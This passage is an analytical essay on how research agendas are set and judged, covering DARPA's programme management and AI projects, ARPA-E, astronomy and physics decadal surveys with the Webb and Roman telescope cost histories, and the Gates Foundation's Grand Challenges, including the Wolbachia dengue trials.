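Every DARPA programme still begins with the Heilmeier questions, according to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*. ARPA-H, a health agency modelled on DARPA, adds one about making the results affordable and accessible (ARPA-H, 2024). In The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0*, a former programme manager calls the questions a "useful conversation starter", not a doctrine.

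The question about tests gives a manager grounds for stopping a project, but it can also push researchers towards whatever they can demonstrate soon. Heilmeier insisted on milestones, and Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, went further by typically giving teams six to nine months to reach a technical target before a "go/no-go" review. One programme, which aimed to connect parts of a computer chip with light, gave teams nine months to build and demonstrate the optical devices. The next phase, two years of linking the devices into networks, had measurable milestones every six months. DARPA's current quantum benchmarking programme also works in stages.

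University researchers' share of DARPA funding fell by nearly half under Tether, and computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was dead. Fuchs is less worried, because managers kept looking for ideas, funding rival approaches and making teams talk to each other. But many calls for proposals now required universities and small companies to work under a large established firm. This made it easier to fit new devices into existing products, but harder for an outsider to lead.

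Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify two key elements of the model: a flexible organisation, and directors with the authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They think it suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, in fields where the usual institutions develop ideas poorly. Technologies often improve slowly, then quickly, then level off, and the model is meant for the first stage. The need for a mission limits where the model can be used, because a director who cannot say what success would look like cannot set the tests that justify moving money from one team to another.

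### Strategic Computing

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to create machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman describe a plan to advance the whole field together. Better chips would make better computers possible, and these would run new AI software, which would run military applications. Each application was meant to appeal to one of the armed services, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. The air force would get a computerised assistant for pilots, the navy would get software to help it manage battles, and the army would get self-driving vehicles.

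The plan set numerical targets. A draft from May 1983 called for machines that drew logical inferences to speed up from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990. Speech systems were to understand 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place such as a cockpit. The plan's two main architects disagreed about how research works. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build up the underlying technology and see what it made possible. He thought fixed milestones suited engineering projects such as the Moon landing, where people knew roughly how to reach the goal. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to win money from Congress and wanted applications with dates. The plan included a pyramid showing Kahn's view and a timeline showing Cooper's, but never reconciled the two views.

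The robotic vehicle shows what went wrong. DARPA hired the aerospace firm Martin Marietta to build it and a dozen or so other groups to work on computer vision. Martin was supposed to use the vision groups' work in the vehicle, but most of the groups signed their contracts after work on it had begun, some more than a year later. DARPA then added a public demonstration in May 1985, so Martin had to buy components off the shelf. The vehicle passed the demonstration, driving 1,016 metres along a road in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace.

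Later demonstrations required higher speeds, bends and obstacles. The vision system was very sensitive to shadows, the angle of the sun and dirt on the road. One program for finding the road assumed that the ground was flat. Another could handle hills but not curves, and a third could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Martin carried out more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. The software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its developers could not test it in a car park.

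DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was an example of Goodhart's law, although nobody had cheated on the test. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour, exceeding the milestone of 10. At a review the next day, panel member Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University criticised the project as "too much demo-driven." The army, its intended customer, had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

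Carnegie Mellon's researchers had meanwhile built their own test van, Navlab, which carried its own power supply, computers and sensors, as well as graduate students. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. With no public demonstrations to prepare for, the researchers could try riskier methods, and a later version reached 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour on a highway. But they largely gave up on combining other groups' software with their own, because it was hard to integrate and often failed outside the laboratory.

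Strategic Computing had the same difficulty throughout. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, and none lasted long. Kahn, Cooper and the official they had brought in to carry out the plan all left in 1985. Short terms for managers may work well in self-contained programmes, but this one depended on people remembering for ten years how the parts should fit together.

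A programme with six rival teams needs only one to succeed, but Strategic Computing needed all its layers to succeed. If each of four layers has an independent 50% chance, all four succeed only about 6% of the time. Roland and Shiman conclude that planners can coordinate components that exist or are within reach, as the Moon programme did, but cannot count on connecting components that researchers have yet to invent. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests the simpler explanation that many of Strategic Computing's goals were premature. Both explanations can be true. Better coordination would not have supplied the missing vision software, but planners who expected some layers to fail might have avoided promising a vehicle that needed all of them.

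Some parts of the programme did well. It produced two planning systems that the navy used. Its speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and it helped to show that computers with very many processors could work. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War repaid all the money spent on AI, but they give no calculation, and agencies like to tell such stories. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if the money had gone to networking research instead. Nobody can know, but the question is fair because a DARPA official had chosen to keep networking out of the programme.

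Roland and Shiman's history is more trustworthy than most accounts of research programmes. DARPA commissioned it, argued with them over who would control the findings, and then withdrew its support. They never saw all the files they asked for, but they found others in former officials' attics and garages, and these largely matched the interviews.

### Shared tests for speech and language

Speech recognition once had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, complained in a letter to an acoustics journal that people in the field behaved more like mad inventors than scientists. He had chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to cut funding for machine translation. Part of his complaint about speech recognition was that a researcher could give an impressive demonstration without anyone learning whether the method worked in general.

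The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho both present the common task as the solution to this problem. In the mid-1980s a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, made taking part in one a condition of funding for speech research, with the government's standards agency as referee. The usual measure was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here N is the number of words the speaker said, S the number the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it missed, and I the number it added. If the speaker says 100 words and the system replaces five, misses three and adds two, the rate is 10%.

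A manager could now defend the programme with a graph, and a team could find out within months whether a rival's idea was better than its own. Liberman reports that error rates typically fell by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they levelled off. Researchers extended the format to translation and other language tasks, and biologists used a similar one for protein structure prediction.

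The common task was probably not the only cause of this progress. Computers were also becoming much faster, which Roland and Shiman say partly explains the speech results. There was no comparison group of similar researchers working without shared tests. But the format fixed the fault Pierce had identified, and word error rate was a good proxy because people who dictate a letter want the right words. It is imperfect because missing "not" counts the same as missing "the". A field that cannot agree on a measure even this good would gain less from the format.

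### The driverless-vehicle races

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004, offering $1 million to the team whose vehicle most quickly completed a course of about 140 miles (230 kilometres) through the Mojave Desert within a time limit. No vehicle finished, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles before it became stuck. In October 2005 DARPA doubled the prize and set a course of 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

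The races avoided several of the earlier vehicle's problems. Each team built a complete system, so no one had to combine software from a dozen contractors, and DARPA did not have to guess in advance which approach was best. It was also much harder for a narrow trick to get a driverless vehicle to the finishing line than along a kilometre of familiar road. The races still tested only part of what people want from a driverless car, because teams received the route as a list of satellite coordinates shortly before the start and there was no ordinary traffic.

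The prize accounts for only part of the progress between the two races. William Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, ran the laboratory that had converted the Navlab van in the 1980s. Sensors and computers had improved greatly since then, and many teams in 2005 had learned from failing the year before. The prize's main contribution was probably to bring these people and technologies together on one date. It also shifted much of the cost onto entrants, who spent their own and their sponsors' money with no promise of getting it back.

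### Explainable AI

From 2017 to 2021 DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI, meaning systems that give users reasons for their outputs. It hoped explanations would help people understand these systems, know when to trust them and use them better. Several teams tried different methods, as in other DARPA programmes. The programme had no equivalent of the word error rate, because how good an explanation is depends on who reads it and what that person needs to do.

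The teams therefore tested explanations on people. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, Matt Turek and two colleagues, who included managers of the programme, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading them could also make performance worse.

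User studies could measure whether a particular group of people did better on a particular task, but not whether an explanation accurately described how the system had reached its answer. A persuasive but false explanation might score well on trust. The programme managers still regarded user studies, with good reason, as the best test available. However, such studies are slow and expensive, and a team cannot rerun one every evening as it can a speech test.

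### Evidence from the energy agency

The best quantitative evidence on the DARPA model comes from ARPA-E, an energy agency that Congress created in 2007 and modelled on DARPA. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to study how its programme directors made decisions. Directors funded more proposals that divided reviewers than a strict ranking by average score would have selected, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. They also often changed the milestones, budgets and timetables of projects under way, and ended some projects early.

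These records show that directors use their powers, whereas many funders have the right to stop a project but rarely do so. It is much harder to tell whether the changes helped. Directors have most reason to step in when a project is in trouble, so the projects they alter may do worse than the rest even if every change was an improvement. Ending the weakest projects also raises the average of those that remain without making any of them better. Nobody can observe what a cancelled project would have achieved with another year.

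In 2020 Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups supported by a related government programme, and other clean-technology start-ups. The ARPA-E companies produced more patents than any of the comparison groups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but their business success did not differ significantly from that of other clean-technology start-ups.

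ARPA-E chose companies it expected to be inventive, so some of their lead in patents may have existed before it paid them anything. The same problem affects the comparison with rejected applicants, whose proposals the agency thought were weaker. Matching companies on age, location or earlier patents removes only differences that researchers can see, and a skilled programme director is supposed to notice others. With just 25 funded companies, the study could also have missed a modest effect on business success. If the agency drew lots among proposals that its directors rated about equally, researchers could separate the effect of the money and management from the directors' skill at choosing companies.

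## Decadal surveys in astronomy and physics

About once a decade since the 1960s, American astronomers have produced a decadal survey, which lists the instruments they want most and is presented to the government as the view of the whole field. They cannot fund six rival teams and accept that most will fail, as a DARPA manager can, because a single space telescope can cost billions of dollars and take 20 years to build. Volunteers write the surveys, as they did the semiconductor roadmaps, but the projects in a survey compete for the same public money, so most people who propose one are unsuccessful.

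### How a survey works

A single committee wrote the first survey, published in 1964, which covered only ground-based telescopes. Astronomers began ranking space missions in the second. There have been seven surveys so far, the latest in 2021. Planetary, solar and Earth scientists have also adopted the format.

The National Academies, a private body that advises the US government, organises the surveys. NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are the main sponsors and help set the terms. *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), the National Academies' review of the whole process, describes how a survey proceeds over about two years.

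1. Researchers send in short papers, known as white papers, arguing for a scientific question or a project. The 2010 astronomy survey received more than 500 papers and proposals.
2. Panels of specialists hear presentations and rank the projects in their own area.
3. An outside contractor estimates the cost and risk of the largest projects. Astronomers first did this for the 2010 survey, and Congress now requires it.
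4. A steering committee of about 20 people merges the panels' lists into one ranked programme, which independent reviewers check.
5. Around the middle of the decade, another committee reviews progress. Congress requires this as well.

John Bahcall chaired the survey published in 1991 and later described it in *Prioritizing Science*. His committee considered about ten times as many projects as it endorsed. After three straw polls, Bahcall drafted a ranking the night before the final vote. The next day each member proposed changes, and the committee soon adopted a list unanimously. Veterans of similar exercises had warned Bahcall to expect tense bargaining, and he thought the process went smoothly because the committee had judged projects only on scientific merit and ignored politics.

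As evidence, Bahcall noted that the committee's first choice among medium-sized projects was adaptive optics, which corrects for atmospheric blurring and was by far the cheapest of them. George Kennan, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, told Bahcall that in all his dealings with governments he could not remember another case where the cheapest recommendation came first.

### Why astronomers and officials accept the list

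Astronomers who accept a survey give up lobbying for their own projects. Bahcall argued that they should do so because officials would otherwise set the priorities, and would do it less well. Optical and infrared astronomers had failed to reach a consensus in earlier surveys, which according to Bahcall had frustrated attempts to get some major facilities. In 1991 they did agree, and they got two 8-metre telescopes.

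Decadal surveys give Congress and the agencies a way to turn lobbyists down. Congress and the agencies are poorly placed to judge whether an X-ray observatory deserves money more than a radio telescope, and a documented consensus means they don't have to. The agencies also help write each survey's instructions, so the result is likely to fit their plans. The National Academies quote a description of the surveys as a "sword and shield". Scientists use them to win approval for new projects, and later to defend those projects against cancellation and rival groups with less support.

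Steven Squyres, who chaired the 2011 planetary survey, recalls that deep cuts threatened his field just as the survey came out. Planetary scientists united in support of the survey, and Congress restored some of the money. Bahcall found that his survey's reputation got him meetings with senior officials. Both men were describing their own work, but Squyres's account includes a changed budget, an effect that citations to a problem list cannot show.

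### How many of the projects get built

*An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys* (Pan and Trimble, 2023) tracks what happened to the projects that astronomers had requested. Very roughly, a third were operating within 15 years, mostly with federal money. Another third came later or relied mainly on state, private or foreign funds. The final third never happened, and Pan and Trimble say astronomers might well not want many of those now. Bahcall's survey did better than most, with 22 of its 29 requests eventually built.

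These figures show how often astronomers got what they asked for, but they don't show how often the ranking was the reason. Some strong projects would probably have found backers without a list. The COBE satellite, the first to study the afterglow of the Big Bang from space, was never quite on a priority list, and NASA built it after a general call for ideas.

### The James Webb telescope

The top priority of the 2001 survey was an infrared successor to the Hubble telescope, later named the James Webb Space Telescope. The National Research Council's *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the New Millennium* (2001) put its cost to the US government at $1 billion. This estimate left out technology development and assumed substantial help from other countries. According to the Associated Press (2019), the original launch target was 2007.

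By the next survey, in 2010, Webb's estimated cost had reached $5 billion. In 2011, NASA made a new plan with a cost of $8.8 billion and a launch in 2018. The telescope launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $9.7 billion, with a smaller mirror than the 2001 survey had described. Even after adjusting for inflation, Webb alone cost more than the $4.7 billion that the whole 2001 programme, with seven major projects and more than a dozen smaller ones, was supposed to cost over the decade.

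The 2001 committee therefore compared projects using a price for Webb that was far too low. It ranked projects mainly on scientific merit but also considered cost-effectiveness, and nobody knows whether it would still have put Webb first at the true price. Pan and Trimble are unsure whether such overruns come from deliberately low first estimates, reluctance to abandon a project after spending so much on it, or both.

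Even when errors in cost estimates are honest, a committee that favours projects expected to produce a lot of science for the money will tend to pick those whose costs their supporters have underestimated the most. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with estimated cost as the proxy.

### Independent cost estimates

For the 2010 survey, the Academies hired the Aerospace Corporation to make its own cost estimates. According to the National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010), the contractor compared each proposed space mission with a database of earlier ones, then added allowances for the usual ways missions grow, such as a heavier spacecraft, a larger rocket or a longer schedule. The result was a curve showing the probability that the mission could be finished within a given budget.

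The contractor's cost estimates for three large space missions averaged 55% higher than the projects' own. According to the contractor's probability curves, the projects' estimates had only a 10 to 15% chance of being enough, while each of its own was meant to have a 70% chance. The contractor had no comparable database for ground-based telescopes, so it extrapolated from existing facilities, and for some projects it could not produce a robust cost estimate.

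### The Roman telescope

The 2010 survey's top choice for space was WFIRST, a telescope that would photograph large areas of sky in infrared light to study dark energy and find planets around other stars. NASA later renamed it after the astronomer Nancy Grace Roman. The survey used the independent cost estimate of $1.6 billion and expected a launch in 2020. According to the National Academies' midterm review, *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), the telescope's moderate cost and risk were important reasons it ranked first.

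The estimate did not hold, partly because of Webb. The National Academies reported that NASA and White House officials had made clear as early as November 2010 that delays to Webb would delay WFIRST. NASA also changed the design, replacing the survey's 1.5-metre telescope with a donated 2.4-metre one and adding a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks a star's light so that astronomers can see planets near it. By 2016 the expected cost was $2.8 billion. Because the contractor had priced the earlier design, the telescope's final cost is not a fair test of the contractor's method.

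The White House proposed cancelling the telescope in its budget for 2019. Congress objected in March 2018, in the report accompanying that year's spending law. *WFIRST Work Continues Despite Budget and Schedule Uncertainty* quotes the report as reaffirming "the importance of the decadal survey process" and rejecting the cancellation of the survey's priorities. The White House tried again in its 2021 budget and also failed. This episode is the best evidence that a ranking affected what got built, because legislators gave the survey as their reason. They may also have cared about jobs at NASA's centres, but they could have protected those jobs with other projects.

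The Roman Space Telescope launched on 30 August 2026, and NASA (2026) released its first images on 7 December. CBS News' *NASA unveils stunning "first light" images from the Roman Space Telescope* (2026) describes the telescope as working almost flawlessly.

| | Webb | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| Survey that ranked it first | 2001 | 2010 |
| Cost estimate at that time | $1.0 billion (2000 dollars) | $1.6 billion (2010 dollars) |
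| Early launch target | 2007 | 2020 |
| Cost around launch | About $9.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Launch | December 2021 | August 2026 |

NASA calls Roman ahead of schedule and under budget. That is true relative to the commitment it made when it confirmed the mission several years ago, which The Space Review reports was to have the telescope ready by May 2027 for no more than $4.3 billion. Relative to the 2010 survey's figures, the telescope was six years late and cost 2.7 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. The committee's ranking should be judged against the survey's figures, because the committee had no others.

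NASA has recently kept closer to its later commitments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *NASA* (2026) that only two of 18 major projects in development had fallen behind schedule in the past year, by a total of two months. Three had gone over budget, by a total of $501 million.

### What the 2015 review recommended

The 2015 review found that, with few exceptions, surveys had recommended more than the agencies could start within the decade. Committees were reluctant to plan for the worst budget for fear of being given it. The review suggested planning for a baseline budget and for rising and falling budgets. It also called for clear "if-then" rules for what to delay, shrink or cancel if money ran short or costs rose.

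The reviewers also warned against specifying designs in too much detail. Survey committees had done this to get more accurate cost estimates, but an early design can still turn out to be far more expensive than estimated. They preferred a "reference mission", an example which shows that the science is possible at roughly a certain cost and which engineers remain free to change.

NASA asked whether astronomers should rank their scientific questions before choosing missions. The reviewers thought this was impossible. Panels for the 2010 survey had produced 20 questions of equal priority and did not want to rank them. The National Academies considered whether it matters more to find habitable planets or to understand how black holes grow, and wrote, "Who can say? Anyone. Who can know? No one." Committees can rank projects because they can also ask whether each is feasible, what it would cost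 and how much progress it would bring. A field with questions but no costed projects will find it much harder to agree on a ranking.

The review found no widespread dissatisfaction with the surveys, but this is weak evidence that they work well. The Academies were assessing their own product, NASA paid for the review, and the Academies relied heavily on people who had run or used the surveys.

### Do consensus rankings favour large projects?

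*The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science* (2016) argues that a giant mission attracts a large group of scientists who all want the same thing, and that they can drown out the supporters of several smaller missions, even when those supporters are more numerous in total. The paper suggests presenting a set of smaller spacecraft as one programme, much as astronomers did in the 1980s when they promoted the Hubble, Chandra and Spitzer telescopes together as the Great Observatories.

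Established projects also have an advantage because the National Academies expect large missions to keep their high rank from one survey to the next. The Academies have warned committees against being swayed by "advocacy and inertia". A committee that needs everyone's agreement is also unlikely to choose an idea that divides experts, whereas the directors of ARPA-E sometimes favoured such ideas.

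Defenders of the surveys can point to protected budgets for small projects. Bahcall's committee left small projects unranked so that agencies could choose them quickly by peer review. The 2001 survey recommended against cutting general research grants to pay for new facilities. The 2010 survey ranked extra money for Explorers, NASA's series of smaller missions, second among its large space items, behind WFIRST. Surveys also demote or drop large projects. An X-ray observatory that ranked second among space missions in 2001 fell to fourth in 2010, and a telescope for finding Earth-like planets disappeared from the list.

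Midterm reviews provide another check. In 2016 the reviewers warned that WFIRST's rising cost could unbalance NASA's programme, and *National Academies To NASA* reports that they asked for an independent assessment before the project went further. NASA commissioned one and then told the project to cut its costs, but the telescope still cost far more than the survey committee had intended.

A separate budget for small projects helps only if overruns elsewhere do not reduce it. The 2015 review found that agencies were generally unwilling to shrink or cancel large missions once development had begun, and that this could seriously harm other programmes. The GAO warned in *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021) that NASA's large projects have "ripple effects on its whole portfolio". The damage to small projects may therefore come less from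 the ranking itself than from what happens after a large project wins, although nobody has counted the small missions that astronomers never proposed because they expected to lose.

### Particle physics

Particle physicists have more trouble dividing their effort among several projects, because progress at the highest energies depends on a single enormous machine. In the 1980s American particle physicists agreed that this machine should be the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Its estimated cost more than doubled, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that a "quiet sadness" still hung over Fermilab, near Chicago, when she arrived a few years later. The agreement among particle physicists did not bind anyone else, and some prominent physicists from other fields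 had publicly opposed the collider.

US particle physicists have their own version of the decadal survey, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5. Its 2014 report planned for several possible budgets, as the Academies' review recommended a year later. It prioritized upgrading the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and building a large neutrino experiment in the United States. The 2023 panel ranked CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the afterglow of the Big Bang, first among new large projects. Astronomers had also recommended CMB-S4 in their 2021 survey, but the Department of Energy and the NSF withdrew their support in 2025. The project had planned to use a site at the South Pole, where the infrastructure was inadequate.

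European physicists updated their strategy in 2026. Their proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres in circumference. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the scientific case as settled but the funding as still uncertain. In October CERN still faced difficult negotiations over the cost of about €16 billion, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). Physicists can rank their own priorities, but at this cost governments are weighing the collider against spending outside physics.

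### Rankings in recent US budgets

For 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24%, which *NASA continues building next-gen Roman Space Telescope despite budget worries* calls the largest cut in the agency's history. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026, and work on the Roman Space Telescope continued. But Congress agreed to end the existing programme to bring rock samples back from Mars, although planetary scientists had made this their highest priority. The programme's estimated cost had risen to as much as $11 billion. Roman was nearly finished and within its latest budget, so its high ranking was much easier to defend.

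## Grand challenges in global health and biology

In January 2003 Bill Gates announced Grand Challenges in Global Health, a programme with $200 million from the Gates Foundation. The foundation published a list of technical barriers to better health in poor countries, then paid scientists to find ways past them. Astronomers, by contrast, rank projects that somebody has already designed. Gates took Hilbert's list of mathematical problems as his model. According to the foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Retrospective (2005-2015)* (2016), its partners had encouraged the comparison because "global health needed the same kind of spur." Unlike Hilbert, the foundation had plenty of money to offer, but its results were harder to judge. Mathematicians could check an answer by reading it, while the foundation might have to wait many years to learn whether an invention had saved anyone.

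### What counted as a grand challenge

*Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003) describes a grand challenge as a call for a specific invention or discovery that would remove a major obstacle to dealing with a serious health problem in poor countries. The advance also had to be feasible and likely to have effects in many countries. HIV and malnutrition did not qualify because they are large problems, not specific obstacles. Anyone proposing a challenge had to name an obstacle and explain how removing it would improve health.

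The format worked best for diseases that scientists understood well enough to say what was needed, even if nobody knew how to achieve it. Varmus and colleagues acknowledge that the format ruled out the exploratory research that usually underlies breakthroughs. In Kuhn's terms, they were looking for puzzles and left out subjects where nobody could yet state one.

The foundation's call for ideas drew 1,048 submissions from 75 countries in under three months. A board of 20 scientists and public health experts merged similar ideas, discussed them for two days in August 2003, and agreed by consensus on 14 challenges, which it announced that October. The board also considered whether many researchers were already working on a problem, since a challenge would then be redundant. Few people who write problem lists apply this test, although it helps determine whether a list will lead to work that wouldn't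 have happened otherwise.

| Goal | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Improve childhood vaccines | 1. Single-dose vaccines for use soon after birth; 2. Vaccines that need no refrigeration; 3. Delivery without needles |
| Create new vaccines | 4. Reliable tests of live vaccines in model systems; 5. Design of antigens (the molecules that provoke an immune response); 6. Knowledge of which immune responses protect people |
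| Control disease-carrying insects | 7. A genetic way to deplete or disable them; 8. A chemical way to do so |
| Improve nutrition | 9. One staple crop with a full range of nutrients |
| Improve drug treatment | 10. Drugs that are less likely to breed resistance |
| Cure lasting infections | 11. Cures for latent infections; 12. Immune-based cures for chronic ones |
| Measure health cheaply | 13. Ways to assess whole populations; 14. Tests for several conditions at the point of care |

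Most of the challenges concern infectious diseases, partly because these diseases account for the widest health gaps between rich and poor countries. Varmus and colleagues add that the causes of infectious diseases are well known, which makes the obstacles easier to describe. The board discussed chronic diseases, clean water and food at length, but left them for later workshops.

More than 1,500 research teams sent outline proposals (press reports put the figure at about 1,600), and reviewers invited just over 400 full proposals, according to the Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards*. The response persuaded Gates to raise the budget to $450 million. Accounts differ on the number of grants because the total kept changing. The foundation first offered 43 worth $436 million, soon increased this to 45 worth $458 million, and later described 44 projects. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges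 in Global Health Grants Awarded* (2005) reports that the teams included leading chemists, engineers and statisticians who had never focused on global health. The grants averaged about $10 million, which fits Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to move scientists to a new topic.

### The verdicts of 2010 and 2014

When the first five-year grants ended, the foundation brought the scientists to Seattle to decide who should get more funding. "We were naïve when we began," Gates said in an interview carried by the Deccan Herald. He had expected several vaccines that needed no refrigeration by 2010, and now said he would be surprised to see even one by 2015. He had also thought some projects would already be saving lives, and now expected this to take about ten more years. He had underestimated how long it takes to get from a laboratory result to clinical trials, cheap manufacturing and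 acceptance in poor countries. He gave the programme an A for drawing attention to what science could do.

Gates estimated that the foundation had not renewed, or might soon not renew, up to two-thirds of the grants. This share differs from the failure rate, because a grant could end for other reasons or continue after its original plan failed. Rafi Ahmed, an immunologist who studied why immune cells become exhausted during long infections, lost his grant because drug companies and the US government were offering him money. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, had planned to reprogramme patients' stem cells to make antibodies against HIV. When this proved too difficult, the foundation changed the grant's goal to putting the genes for newly discovered antibodies into muscle cells.

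The work on heat-stable vaccines failed even though the techniques worked. Abraham Sonenshein of Tufts University put tetanus vaccine proteins into a bacterial spore that survives heat. Robert Sievers of the University of Colorado attached a measles vaccine to a sugar that people could store dry and inhale. Neither man's grant was extended. Clinics would still need refrigerators for their other vaccines, so making one or two heat-stable would save little.

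Steven Buchsbaum, an official at the foundation, later accepted that the fault lay in how the challenge was posed. Buchsbaum (2014) wrote in *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* that it had considered only the scientific barriers and had given too little weight to the regulatory and commercial ones. The board had asked for a path from each roadblock to better health, but this challenge left out the steps between solving the scientific problem and improving health.

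From 2007 the foundation turned to grants of $100,000, with more money for ideas that looked promising. Buchsbaum's reason was that large commitments had made it hard to change course (Mungcal 2010, *Gates Foundation Changes Strategy for Global Health Research*). Gates conceded that $100,000 would not pay for a breakthrough, but said it would let a scientist add a new goal to existing work and would fund more work in a developing country.

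The small grants also produced some evidence on whether a published challenge changes what people work on. The foundation accepted only about 3% of the ideas it received, and it once surveyed applicants it had turned down. Buchsbaum reports that 43% said they had formed their idea in response to the challenge, while 8% had found money for it elsewhere. The first figure may be inflated, since applicants may have wanted to please a funder they hoped to approach again, but the survey is still more direct evidence than citations. Because so few applicants found other funding, the list would probably have led to much less work without grants attached.

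Gates spoke about the programme at its tenth anniversary in 2014. By then the foundation had spent $1 billion on it, including the small grants. He used the word "naive" four times in his remarks, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*, which also reported that no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. The foundation expected about 20% of the original projects to have a practical effect, which Gates said was about what he had expected at the start. Harold Varmus, who had chaired the board that chose the challenges, asked whether the programme had been a success and answered, "We don't know."

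### Mosquitoes that block dengue

One of the original grants, for $7 million, went to Scott O'Neill, a biologist at the University of Queensland. O'Neill worked on *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects but does not naturally occur in *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that spreads dengue. Dengue causes an estimated 50 to 100 million illnesses a year. The virus has to develop inside a mosquito for a week or more before a bite can pass it on, so O'Neill planned to use a strain of *Wolbachia* that shortened mosquitoes' lives.

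He then learned that *Wolbachia* could also stop the virus from multiplying inside the mosquito, which became the basis of the method. He could change his approach because the challenge specified a goal but not how to reach it. The bacterium spreads on its own because infected females pass it to their offspring, while the eggs of uninfected females do not survive if they mate with infected males. After a few months of releases, most of the local mosquitoes carry it.

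*Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (Utarini, Indriani and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the method in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. The researchers divided an area with about 312,000 residents into 24 clusters of roughly one square kilometre and randomly chose 12 to receive *Wolbachia* mosquitoes in 2017. All 24 kept their usual mosquito control. During the next 27 months, a median of about 96% of mosquitoes in the treated clusters carried the bacterium.

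The trial used a test-negative design. Staff at 18 clinics enrolled people aged 3 to 45 who had a recent fever with no obvious cause. Blood tests showed who had dengue, and the other patients served as controls. *Wolbachia* should not affect other kinds of fever, so the controls show how many feverish people from each area come to a clinic anyway. If the mosquitoes made no difference, dengue patients would be as likely as controls to live in a treated cluster.

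| | Dengue | Other fevers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated clusters | 67 | 2,838 | 2,905 |
| Untreated clusters | 318 | 3,083 | 3,401 |

The odds ratio is (67 ÷ 2,838) ÷ (318 ÷ 3,083), or about 0.23. Efficacy is 1 minus this ratio, or 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 85%. Efficacy against hospitalization was 86%, with 13 dengue patients from treated clusters going to hospital compared with 102 from untreated ones.

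The trial had no placebo, and the pandemic stopped it at 385 of the planned 400 dengue cases. Some *Wolbachia* mosquitoes also drifted into untreated clusters, which might have hidden part of the benefit, but the estimated benefit did not rise when Utarini and colleagues accounted for this movement. None of these weaknesses could plausibly explain an effect this large.

A second randomised trial, in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, was a stricter test because it could also detect infections without symptoms. Researchers gave nearly 6,000 schoolchildren routine blood tests from 2020 to 2024. *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* (Davis, 2026) reports the results, which the researchers presented on 21 November. About 4% of tests were positive in areas with *Wolbachia* mosquitoes and 14% elsewhere. Efficacy was 68.5% against dengue and 73.3% against chikungunya, another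 virus that the same mosquito carries. The effect held during Brazil's severe dengue outbreak of 2024, according to ABC News' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off* (2026).

The method is still far from worldwide use. A World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group accepted its public health value in December 2020, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). But the method does not yet have WHO prequalification, an endorsement that would help it spread. Albert Ko, a leader of the Brazilian trial, warns that transmission continues at a lower level and that poor countries may struggle to pay. Singapore plans to spend $500 million on *Wolbachia* mosquitoes. It has also tried a different technique, described by Lim, Chong and Chang (2026), that releases only infected males to shrink the mosquito population. The virus may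 eventually evolve resistance to *Wolbachia*, although the bacterium seems to block it in several ways at once, which should make this harder.

### How the date changes the verdict

By 2014, $1 billion in spending had produced no significant improvement in health. By 2021, one of the first 44 projects had passed a rigorous trial, and by 2026 two trials on different continents had produced consistent results. Gates's original timetable was far too short, but his revised guess in 2010 of about ten years was nearly right for the best project.

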